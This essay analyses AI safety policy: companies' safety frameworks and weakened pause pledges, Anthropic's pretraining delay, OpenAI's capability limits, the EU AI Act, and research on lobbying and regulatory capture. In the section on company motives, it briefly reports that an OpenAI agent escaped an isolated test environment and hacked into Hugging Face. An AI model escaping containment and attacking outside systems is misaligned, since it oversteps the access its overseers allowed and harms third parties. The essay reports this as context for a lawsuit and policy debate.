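The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. METR had earlier found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of eight companies, including these four. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and one of its seven graders founded Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 1047, so its grades deserve some caution. But anyone can check these changes by comparing the published versions of the frameworks.

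The main reason the companies gave was competition. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion of business to its rivals by delaying a model alone, and $50 billion in a disaster. The delay pays only if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If the rivals delay too, it loses no business to them, so even a small reduction in risk makes the delay worthwhile. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. According to the institute, all of these offers depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

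Laws may also have contributed to the retreat. California's SB 53, which fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, took effect in January 2026, a month before Anthropic revised its pledge. Such fines give companies a reason to promise less. However, the maximum fine of $1 million is far less than a delay would cost, so competition was probably the stronger reason.

The same four companies also dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept some limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost its contract.

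### Pacing the frontier

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from its main model-building teams to work that included alignment.

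Anthropic paused pretraining on its own nine months after weakening its promise to do so. A post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week pause is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei also wants a law to slow down all AI companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists its five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei thinks a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

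OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

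OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (in practice, often parts of words) in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it an even chance has a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a score that developers must not go below without proving their safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether humans can still monitor the models.

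Both companies had also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

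### Four possible motives

| Motive | Anthropic's delay | OpenAI's proposed limits | Assessors inside both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Evidence against: rivals gain at least six weeks | Fits well: shared limits would also bind rivals | Weak: access shows customers that a company is careful, but risks leaks |
| Liability | Weak: Anthropic reported no incident | Plausible: California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier | Plausible, especially for OpenAI: independent reports help in court |
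| Share sale | Weak: Anthropic announced it after its stock market debut | No clear link | Plausible for Anthropic: access came about a month before the debut |
| Belief | Fits well: the company bore a cost it had no duty to bear | Fits its chief scientist, who had argued for shared limits since September | Fits METR, which promoted frameworks before there was a market for them |

The lawsuit concerned an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and asked a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major lab faced the same problem, and it listed independent reports among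 the steps it had taken.

Liability may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its proposal, but the argument behind it is older. On September 6, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that developers could not responsibly keep building bigger models at full speed for long, because none had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments. In November he proposed perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

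OpenAI's proposal requires nothing of the company until other developers agree, so it is weak evidence of motive. OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models, at what it described as "a real competitive cost", is better evidence. However, an agent had just escaped from a training environment, and a company that cared only about lawsuits might also have paused. Brockman signed the call for limits on every lab, but he also helps to fund the network that fights state AI laws.

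Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company acting on belief, since its rivals did not share the burden. Anthropic, which had just listed its shares, also had a commercial reason to protect its weights, its most valuable asset, from theft. That reason explains the security work better than it explains the 14-day wait, which slows Anthropic's own research. Investors usually dislike late products, so the delay was probably not meant to please them.

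### Europe makes the format binding

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for AI according to risk. Lawmakers at first paid little attention to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that France proposed bringing these models under the Act but 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In late 2023 the three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete.

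Between the two positions, France gained a company that stood to lose from the Act. The start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been the French minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. O warned that high compliance costs in the Act "could kill Mistral". This is some of the best evidence that interests mattered in the European case, because Mistral emerged just before the government changed its mind. But Macron had believed in building up French technology companies since 2017, and this belief made his government receptive to Mistral.

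Against the three governments' wishes, the final Act put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with more for developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". For example, developers in this second group must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident.

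The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to do so. The code's chapter on safety and security follows the format of the company frameworks. It requires developers to define levels of risk by what a model can do. The levels must also be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Many company frameworks do not meet that standard.

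Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the European code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Existing practice explains some of this, since most of the signatories already had safety frameworks. But Meta refused despite having one, and Mistral signed but had not published one by mid-2026.

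Europe then amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

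Interests can explain why Europe delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept those for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while most developers covered by the general-purpose rules are American. European companies that build products on those developers' models may also prefer the duties to fall on the developers. Safety arguments could have led to the same choice if officials thought the most powerful models were the most dangerous.

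### Safety goes out of fashion

European governments made these choices while many others were losing interest in AI safety. The 2025 statement on AI by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, did not contain the word "safety", though two years earlier the group had launched a process that led to a code of conduct on testing for biological threats. Governments called their 2023 meeting in Britain the AI Safety Summit, but they called the 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and the 2026 meeting in India the AI Impact Summit. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI.

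Kraus attributes the change to President Trump's opposition to regulation, competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. France changed its position in 2023, before Trump returned to office, so he cannot be the only cause. Evidence that AI is profitable supports both the interests and the ideas accounts, because it gives companies more at stake and also gives ministers an honest reason to think they had worried too much.

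CSIS found that AI safety practices lasted better than the word "safety". All nine sets of rules it compared, from Seoul to Illinois, include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risks, and some form of publication. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, the American AI safety institute, by then renamed, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

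### Are the promises a defence against the law?

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that voluntary safety work can serve to keep regulators away. They compare it to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire from crossing it. Companies describe their tests as rigorous, which suggests the public can rely on if-then promises. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which suggests it is too early for detailed laws. Companies then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

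Yew and Judge quote both OpenAI and Anthropic on the second point. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called the state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". When Anthropic launched its policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change how they used its chatbot or make the chatbot less available. Critics have made a similar charge against OpenAI, describing its policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*).

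Yew and Judge are persuasive here about how the language works, but they do not establish why companies use it or whether it changed any votes. They accept that the practices may also protect people. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is consistent with their account, since he asked for rules based on more evidence. Amodei's later behaviour fits it less well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that politics moves too slowly for AI, and by November 2026 he was asking Congress for audits and speed limits. He may have changed his mind because the models improved, or because a larger company can more easily afford to comply with the rules.

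Written promises can give governments something to enforce. California's legislators were able to require developers to follow their own safety frameworks because those frameworks already existed. The European code could build on a format that companies already understood. California's attorney general could accuse OpenAI of deception because the company had made public claims about safety, and he used its own reports of misbehaving agents as evidence.

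But other developers will also learn from the lawsuit that candour is risky, and their lawyers can respond by writing vaguer promises and disclosing fewer failures. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Enforcing a company's own promises works only if somebody else sets a minimum for what it must promise. The European code begins to set that minimum, while California lets developers decide what to promise.

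### The four tests

The order of events suggests that ideas mattered more at the start and interests more later. Before any law or customer required it, METR proposed safety frameworks and Anthropic adopted one. METR has since helped to spread the format, catalogued the resulting frameworks and placed staff inside two companies, which makes it a good example of an epistemic community. But companies retreated from their pledges to pause as competition intensified, and France changed its position once it had Mistral to protect.

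No organised group clearly lost from the voluntary frameworks. The developers' loss was more serious in Europe, where they accepted duties that three large governments had tried to block. That loss is smaller than it looks for developers that already had frameworks, and the Commission has not yet shown how strictly it will enforce the code.

Differences between similar companies are the strongest evidence that beliefs influence the adoption of safety rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI sell similar products, yet the institute graded their frameworks B-, C+ and D. It found that xAI had no procedure for using dangerous test results in release decisions. Anthropic's reputation for caution may attract customers, but xAI could have sought the same reputation and did not.

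The text mostly supports the view that interests drive adoption. Commitments to testing, reporting and security survived nearly every revision. The promises that weakened were those that could stop a company from building its next model while its competitors continued. Companies also kept a say over what assessors may publish.

### What each account predicts

If interests drive these commitments, frameworks will grow longer, but their pause clauses will still depend on what rivals do. Developers will agree on a perplexity limit only if each can still train its next planned model. They will support laws that require frameworks and assessors of their own choosing, and will oppose giving an outside body the power to block a release. Assessors will keep their access as long as their findings do little commercial damage.

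If beliefs drive safety limits, the limits will tighten as evidence of danger grows, even if some rivals refuse to adopt them. Developers would accept, for the first time, a limit that stops them from building a model they already want to build, and Amodei's five principles would appear in federal law with penalties. Europe might add compulsory outside evaluation, which the AI Act does not require.

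The first evidence may come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if necessary. If the company finds its safeguards inadequate and waits while a competitor releases a stronger model, it will be hard to deny that belief influenced the decision. Starting on time would be weaker evidence, because six weeks may have been enough to finish the work.

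## Studies of many policy fights and of AI lobbying

Most of the cases so far are well known because something changed, and a writer who favoured either ideas or interests as the explanation could pick other cases that fit it better. Some researchers avoid this problem by recording who got what they wanted across a large sample of policy questions. Others have counted what companies, campaigners and legislators do about AI. Money predicts the winner less well than a simple interest-group account suggests, but most of these studies look only at fights that took place.

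### Winners and losers across many issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, followed 98 issues in Washington. They chose the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists which one each had worked on most recently, so that the list would include obscure issues as well as famous ones. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of them. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

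Money can still matter. Rich organisations often work on both sides of an issue, and existing policy reflects earlier victories, so a wealthy group that likes it can win by preventing change. In some states, the advantage of defending existing policy has shifted from AI developers to supporters of safety rules. Campaigners in California had to push for change when the state had no law on frontier models, but developers who want to cancel the Illinois audits are now the ones who must change existing policy.

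In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a conclusion closer to Olson's. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, and added up the positions of powerful interest groups. With all three in one equation, a shift from the lowest support to the highest among average citizens raised the chance of adoption by 3 percentage points. The same shift among affluent citizens raised it by 76 points, and among interest groups by 56 points.

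Critics objected that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard for any equation to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle on 47 percent. The original equation also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Counting wins, however, gives a minor question the same weight as a large tax cut. The criticism weakens the claim about affluent citizens more than the one about organised groups. It also doesn't explain why the two income groups agree so often, though shared beliefs are one possible reason.

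### How AI companies try to influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

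| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and solutions, for example by offering their own safety policies as a model |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and professorships, and supply computing power |
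| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details about their models and publicise favourable uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies shape news coverage that in turn influences officials |

Nearly all of these channels work by changing what officials know or believe. Companies may have material reasons to lobby, but they pursue their interests largely through ideas, as one would expect from Rodrik's argument about public appeals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which always has more statistics.

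Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is further evidence against Andreessen's theory of a government-protected cartel. Most of the experts also did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

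The counts measure what well-placed people noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. They are also dated. Only four experts named donations and gifts as important, but eighteen months later the industry's first large super PAC network began raising money.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of influence in 100 news articles about four AI policy events and identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were influence over how people discuss AI, and evasion or disputed readings of existing law. Companies and governments most often justified these tactics by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. But journalists write about controversy, so news articles probably overstate how common the tactics are, and a list of tactics cannot show how often they worked.

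### Evidence in public comments

One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. American agencies have to invite written comments on proposed rules and consider them, so researchers can check what companies submit. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short submissions and duplicates from mass campaigns, then used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

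Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

All types of organisation commonly cited their own work. About one in twenty commenters, 38 in all, accounted for 55 percent of these citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, so heavy self-citation came from campaigners as much as from companies.

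Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a way to capture regulators. This is sound for comments, but a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite sources in its comments. Firms may also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study also cannot show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the requests for comment have not yet led to one.

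### Business opinion in Europe

In 2020 the European Commission asked for views on the plans that became the AI Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 answers from organisations based in the EU. Respondents rated six concerns, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

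| Type of organisation | Worry about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other organisations and wanted looser rules, although their average answers were still close to "important". This gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. From the bottom to the top of a 0-to-10 index of sector strength, a business's predicted worry fell from about 4.1 to 3.8, and its support for strict rules fell from 4.4 to 4.1.

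In this survey, the mix of industries predicts positions, which is consistent with the interest-group account, but those positions include a belief about how worrying AI is. People who work in a strong AI industry may worry less because they understand the technology better or because they benefit from its success, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Technology companies also seemed less worried than other businesses, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. They wanted equally strict rules, and Tallberg and colleagues suggest that this may be because they wanted a predictable legal environment.

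Ratings like these cost a company nothing. In June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer regulation. By then the requirements were specific enough for firms to estimate what compliance would cost.

### Which American states act

Two studies examine why some states are more active on AI than others. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, covers 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Like the study of bank branching, it estimated which features of a state were associated with earlier adoption. A state's odds of adopting its first AI law in a given year were about 65 percent lower for each additional percentage point of unemployment. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic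 control were more likely to adopt one, but the evidence for both findings is weaker. Adoption by a neighbouring state made no detectable difference.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI when voters are worried about jobs, because legislators think voters see AI as a threat to employment. If so, legislators' beliefs about public opinion matter. However, unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also interrupted many legislative sessions. The study also found a negative effect of inflation, but it used the national rate, which was the same for every state in a given year and so cannot explain differences between states.

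In votes on individual bills, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support bills that protected consumers from AI, though the predicted chance that a Republican would vote for such a bill was still 84 percent. There was no clear party divide on bills that mainly promoted economic growth. Leaders rarely hold a final vote that they expect to lose, so these votes are weak evidence about the bills that died in committee.

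Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, counted 385 bills introduced up to October 2025. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same result. The most active states had either young populations and Democratic-leaning voters, or high incomes and a Democratic governor. The least active had either Republican-leaning voters, or older populations combined with low incomes or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues infer that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, and that others object to regulating it on principle.

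Six states met both conditions for high activity: California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington. Three of them have since enacted the frontier AI laws. That is a good record for such a simple method, but the method doesn't explain why the other three haven't, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

Neither study measured lobbying or compared the size of each state's AI industry, so they cannot weigh interests against ideas as the banking study could with its data on small banks' share of assets. Party control is not a substitute for these measures, because a party has both convictions and donors. The bills also covered subjects as varied as facial recognition and insurance, and frontier developers may have had no stake in most of them.

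### A race between learning and power

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) offers a theory of when to regulate a new technology. Officials cannot know in advance which rules it needs. They learn mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry more political power, through its employees and suppliers, their spread across electoral districts, its money, and the public's sympathy for it. By the time officials know what to require, the industry may be able to block the rules. Callander points to cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

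Suppose officials need to observe $200 billion of sales before they know the right rule, and the industry can block any rule once it sells more than $100 billion a year. If sales start at $10 billion and double annually, officials have observed only $150 billion by the end of the fourth year. Sales reach $160 billion in the fifth, so the industry can block any rule. If sales grow by 50 percent a year instead, officials have observed $208 billion by the end of the sixth year, when annual sales are only $76 billion, so they have time to act before the industry can block them.

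Callander does not recommend holding the industry back, because that would also hold back useful innovation. Congress could instead decide early which agency will regulate AI and leave the rules until officials know more. Repealing such a law would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Callander asks how finance would look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. Another option is to keep the richest parts of the industry in separate companies from the parts with the most employees or the greatest public appeal. The companies might then oppose one another in politics and reveal what they know about the technology's dangers.

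Lobbying could also harm competition, because the first companies to succeed can push for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers may then copy those methods to avoid a political fight, even when another approach would work better.

The derivatives case partly fits this theory, since Congress stopped the CFTC from acting once the market had grown large. But the CFTC had existed for more than twenty years, so giving an agency authority early does not guarantee that the agency will keep it. The Dodd-Frank Act also suggests that a crisis can take away an industry's public support faster than growth adds to its power.

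AI has not followed the simplest version of the theory either. The industry grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, while the number of states with frontier safety laws rose from none to three. Its growth brought unpopular data centres, and the industry split politically even though no rule was designed to divide it.

### Easy to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology rules in general are vulnerable too, for several reasons. One is Olson's argument about concentrated and diffuse stakes. Another is that regulators cannot gather enough information about a fast-moving industry, so they turn to its experts for guidance. A third is that procedural requirements make a bad rule slow to correct. Dickinson would mostly rely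 on general laws about fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which courts can apply to new technologies.

Callander and Dickinson both expect the industry to gain influence over policy, but they draw opposite conclusions about acting early. They differ partly over how much harm a captured rule does. Suppose an early rule would be worth $10 billion to the public if it worked and would cost the public $5 billion if the industry captured it. The rule is worth passing if the chance of capture is below two-thirds. If capture only made the rule useless, at a cost of $100 million, the rule would be worth passing if that chance were below 99 percent.

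The evidence on AI so far points to weakened rules more than to rules that shut out competitors. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected this, and legislators in California and New York cut duties while exempting smaller companies. Early action therefore looks less risky than Dickinson suggests, except that a weak federal law overriding stronger state laws could do more damage than no federal law.

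### Fights that never start

All these counts leave out proposals that never reached the stage where the counting began. Baumgartner and colleagues started from issues that lobbyists were already working on, Gilens and Page from questions that pollsters had chosen to ask, and the state studies from bills.

Suppose campaigners want 100 different safety rules, and the industry persuades officials that 60 of them are unrealistic before anyone drafts a bill. It then defeats half of the remaining 40. A researcher who counted bills would put the industry's success rate at 50 percent, when it is actually 80 percent. Agenda-setting, the channel experts named most often, is therefore the one these methods measure worst.

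Shared beliefs are just as hard to count. When officials and companies agree, nobody needs to lobby hard and there may be no vote to study. None of the experts interviewed thought officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. But people who share an assumption have trouble noticing it, and several of the experts worked in the same small policy world as the officials.

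The counts can also exaggerate the industry's success. Sponsors sometimes include a demanding clause that they expect to trade away, and a researcher who records its removal as an industry win will overstate what the lobbyists achieved. Drafting records help, but only with clauses that appeared in a draft. The drafts of SB 53 show that legislators removed the audits, but not why the shutdown requirement from SB 1047 was never included.

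## What each account advises people who want AI safety rules

People who want AI safety rules have to choose a strategy without knowing whether ideas or interests matter more. They can concentrate on persuading officials, on recruiting allies who would profit from the rules, or on wording and enforcement that companies cannot easily manipulate. Each strategy faces a serious objection, and some critics think government regulation would make AI more dangerous.

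### Persuading officials

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advises advocates to make better arguments and to look for measures that serve goals officials already have. For example, preparing for an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid appeals to a minister who has no interest in AI safety itself. Whittlestone warns against passing off a safety policy as something else, and recommends having blueprints ready for when an incident revives interest.

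A blueprint is most useful as a finished bill. The drafter has to decide which agency will enforce the rule and what the penalty for a violation will be, which a research paper can leave open. The drafter also has to choose words that both parties can use. President Biden's 2023 order on AI needed no Republican votes, and Trump cancelled it when he returned to office. In Illinois, by contrast, legislators amended the audit bill to answer concerns from Senate Republicans, according to the Daily Herald. But new wording can change a policy. Officials who hear "security" instead of "safety" may test whether models could help foreign enemies and neglect the risk that a company loses control of its own system.

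Experts are already starting to agree on outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Its many contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who campaigned for SB 1047, and Dean Ball, who opposed it. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

The usual objection to warnings is that advocates lose credibility when the warnings do not come true or when scientists revise them, as they did with genetic engineering in the late 1970s and ozone in the early 1980s. Even a well-calibrated advocate has this problem. If an advocate correctly gives five independent disasters a 10 percent chance each, there is a 59 percent chance that none will happen, and the advocate will then seem to have been wrong five times. It is safer to make predictions that others can check within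 a year, such as what the next model will be able to do, and to say in advance which results would justify a looser rule.

Ideas also need people to take them to legislators. One campaigner estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and argued that many good proposals had never reached anyone who could enact them as a result. More advocates would help only if the researchers supported the resulting bills. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, finds it puzzling that writers who fear large AI disasters and want targeted rules against them so often oppose the actual bills.

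### Recruiting allies who profit

Someone who thinks interests drive adoption would start with the split among developers and propose duties that some of them already meet. They would then try to create businesses that depend on the rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy and require frontier developers who sell to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have their own reason to want good audits, since they would pay for accidents.

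Auditors alone would make a weak lobby. If six developers each paid $5 million a year for audits and the auditors kept a fifth as profit, their combined profit would be $6 million a year. Three donations to the AI industry's main super PAC totaled $75 million. Auditors could still help defend a rule once it exists, because they would notice a quiet attempt to weaken it and their income would depend on the rule.

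Compensating companies is harder in AI than it was in clean air law, where Congress could give a utility more pollution allowances without raising the cap on total emissions. The favours AI developers want most are a federal override of state laws and protection from lawsuits, and both would remove safeguards the public already has. Government contracts or a long phase-in period would do less damage.

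Callander argues that an industry gains political power as it grows, which is a reason to act early. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation for now and building up the government's ability to regulate competently later. Both approaches support hiring experts and collecting information immediately. They differ on whether Congress will still be able to act once it knows what to do, and an advocate who doubts it will should want some binding duties in the first law.

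The strongest objection to recruiting such allies is that they will also want to write the rule, as eastern coal producers did in 1977. The Daily Herald lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments in Illinois on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information. Companies that will be audited know a great deal about these subjects, but they also gain from lenient requirements.

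Auditors have their own preferences about AI safety rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence means. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These proposals are sensible, but they could favour established assurance firms over small technical nonprofits such as METR. Officials can agree with Desai about the problem and still ask someone else to set the requirements for auditors.

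### Keeping the rule out of the firms' hands

Advocates who most fear regulatory capture would write narrow duties. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), regulation that is too vague will very likely lead officials to defer to standards that industry offers. A duty to report the results of named tests within 30 days leaves less to interpret than a duty to "manage catastrophic risk". Because precise tests go out of date, a statute can leave them out and instead specify who sets them, how often that body must revise them and what it must publish.

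Publication matters because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret standard favours the companies. In September 2026 a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing a test can teach developers to pass it and attackers to exploit what it reveals, which justifies keeping some questions and results confidential, but not the criteria or the names of the people who set them.

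*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows several safeguards from financial regulation:

- officials wait for a period before they can join an AI company;
- agencies disclose private meetings;
- rule-making panels include several kinds of member;
- agencies employ their own machine-learning experts to check what companies tell them.

The waiting period makes hiring harder, because few people have the necessary skills and some will refuse a government job that restricts their next one. It also does nothing about cultural capture, which does not depend on job offers. In-house expertise addresses cultural capture better, because staff who can run their own tests have less reason to rely on a company's reputation.

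A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. One would have suited the 1977 scrubber requirement, which outlived the coalition behind it. But sunset clauses also end good rules, and developers would only have to block renewal, on a date they can plan for. A compulsory review that keeps the old rule in force until legislators replace it exposes a bad rule without automatically repealing it.

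### The argument that regulation is unsafe

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI may be extremely dangerous but opposes giving governments more control over it. Tabarrok argues that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. They have strong reasons, however, to want AI for weapons, policing and propaganda. Tabarrok compares AI with nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power and built enormous arsenals.

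Tabarrok also expects organised groups to turn any law that safety advocates win to their own ends. At a 2023 Senate hearing on AI, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. The main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Environmentalists won the law around 1970. By Tabarrok's account, it now exempts many oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and so obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. A permit system for AI models could also end up working against its original purpose.

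The essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers made several good replies. tlevin listed the Clean Air Act and the ban on CFCs among regulations that had worked, and argued that Tabarrok would have to show why AI rules should resemble the failures. Mjreard pointed out that if safety advocates stay out of policymaking, other lobbies will still take part, and the resulting regulation will lack the advocates' ideas. David Mathers added that a government can leave AI companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so opposing regulation does not prevent an arms race.

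In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Tabarrok argued that firms often look further ahead than politicians. For example, a retiring farmer will not exhaust the soil in the last season, because the farm would then sell for less. This argument applies to damage that lowers the value of the property being sold. But an AI developer's share price doesn't reflect the harm its model might do to strangers unless the developer expects to pay for that harm, and Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

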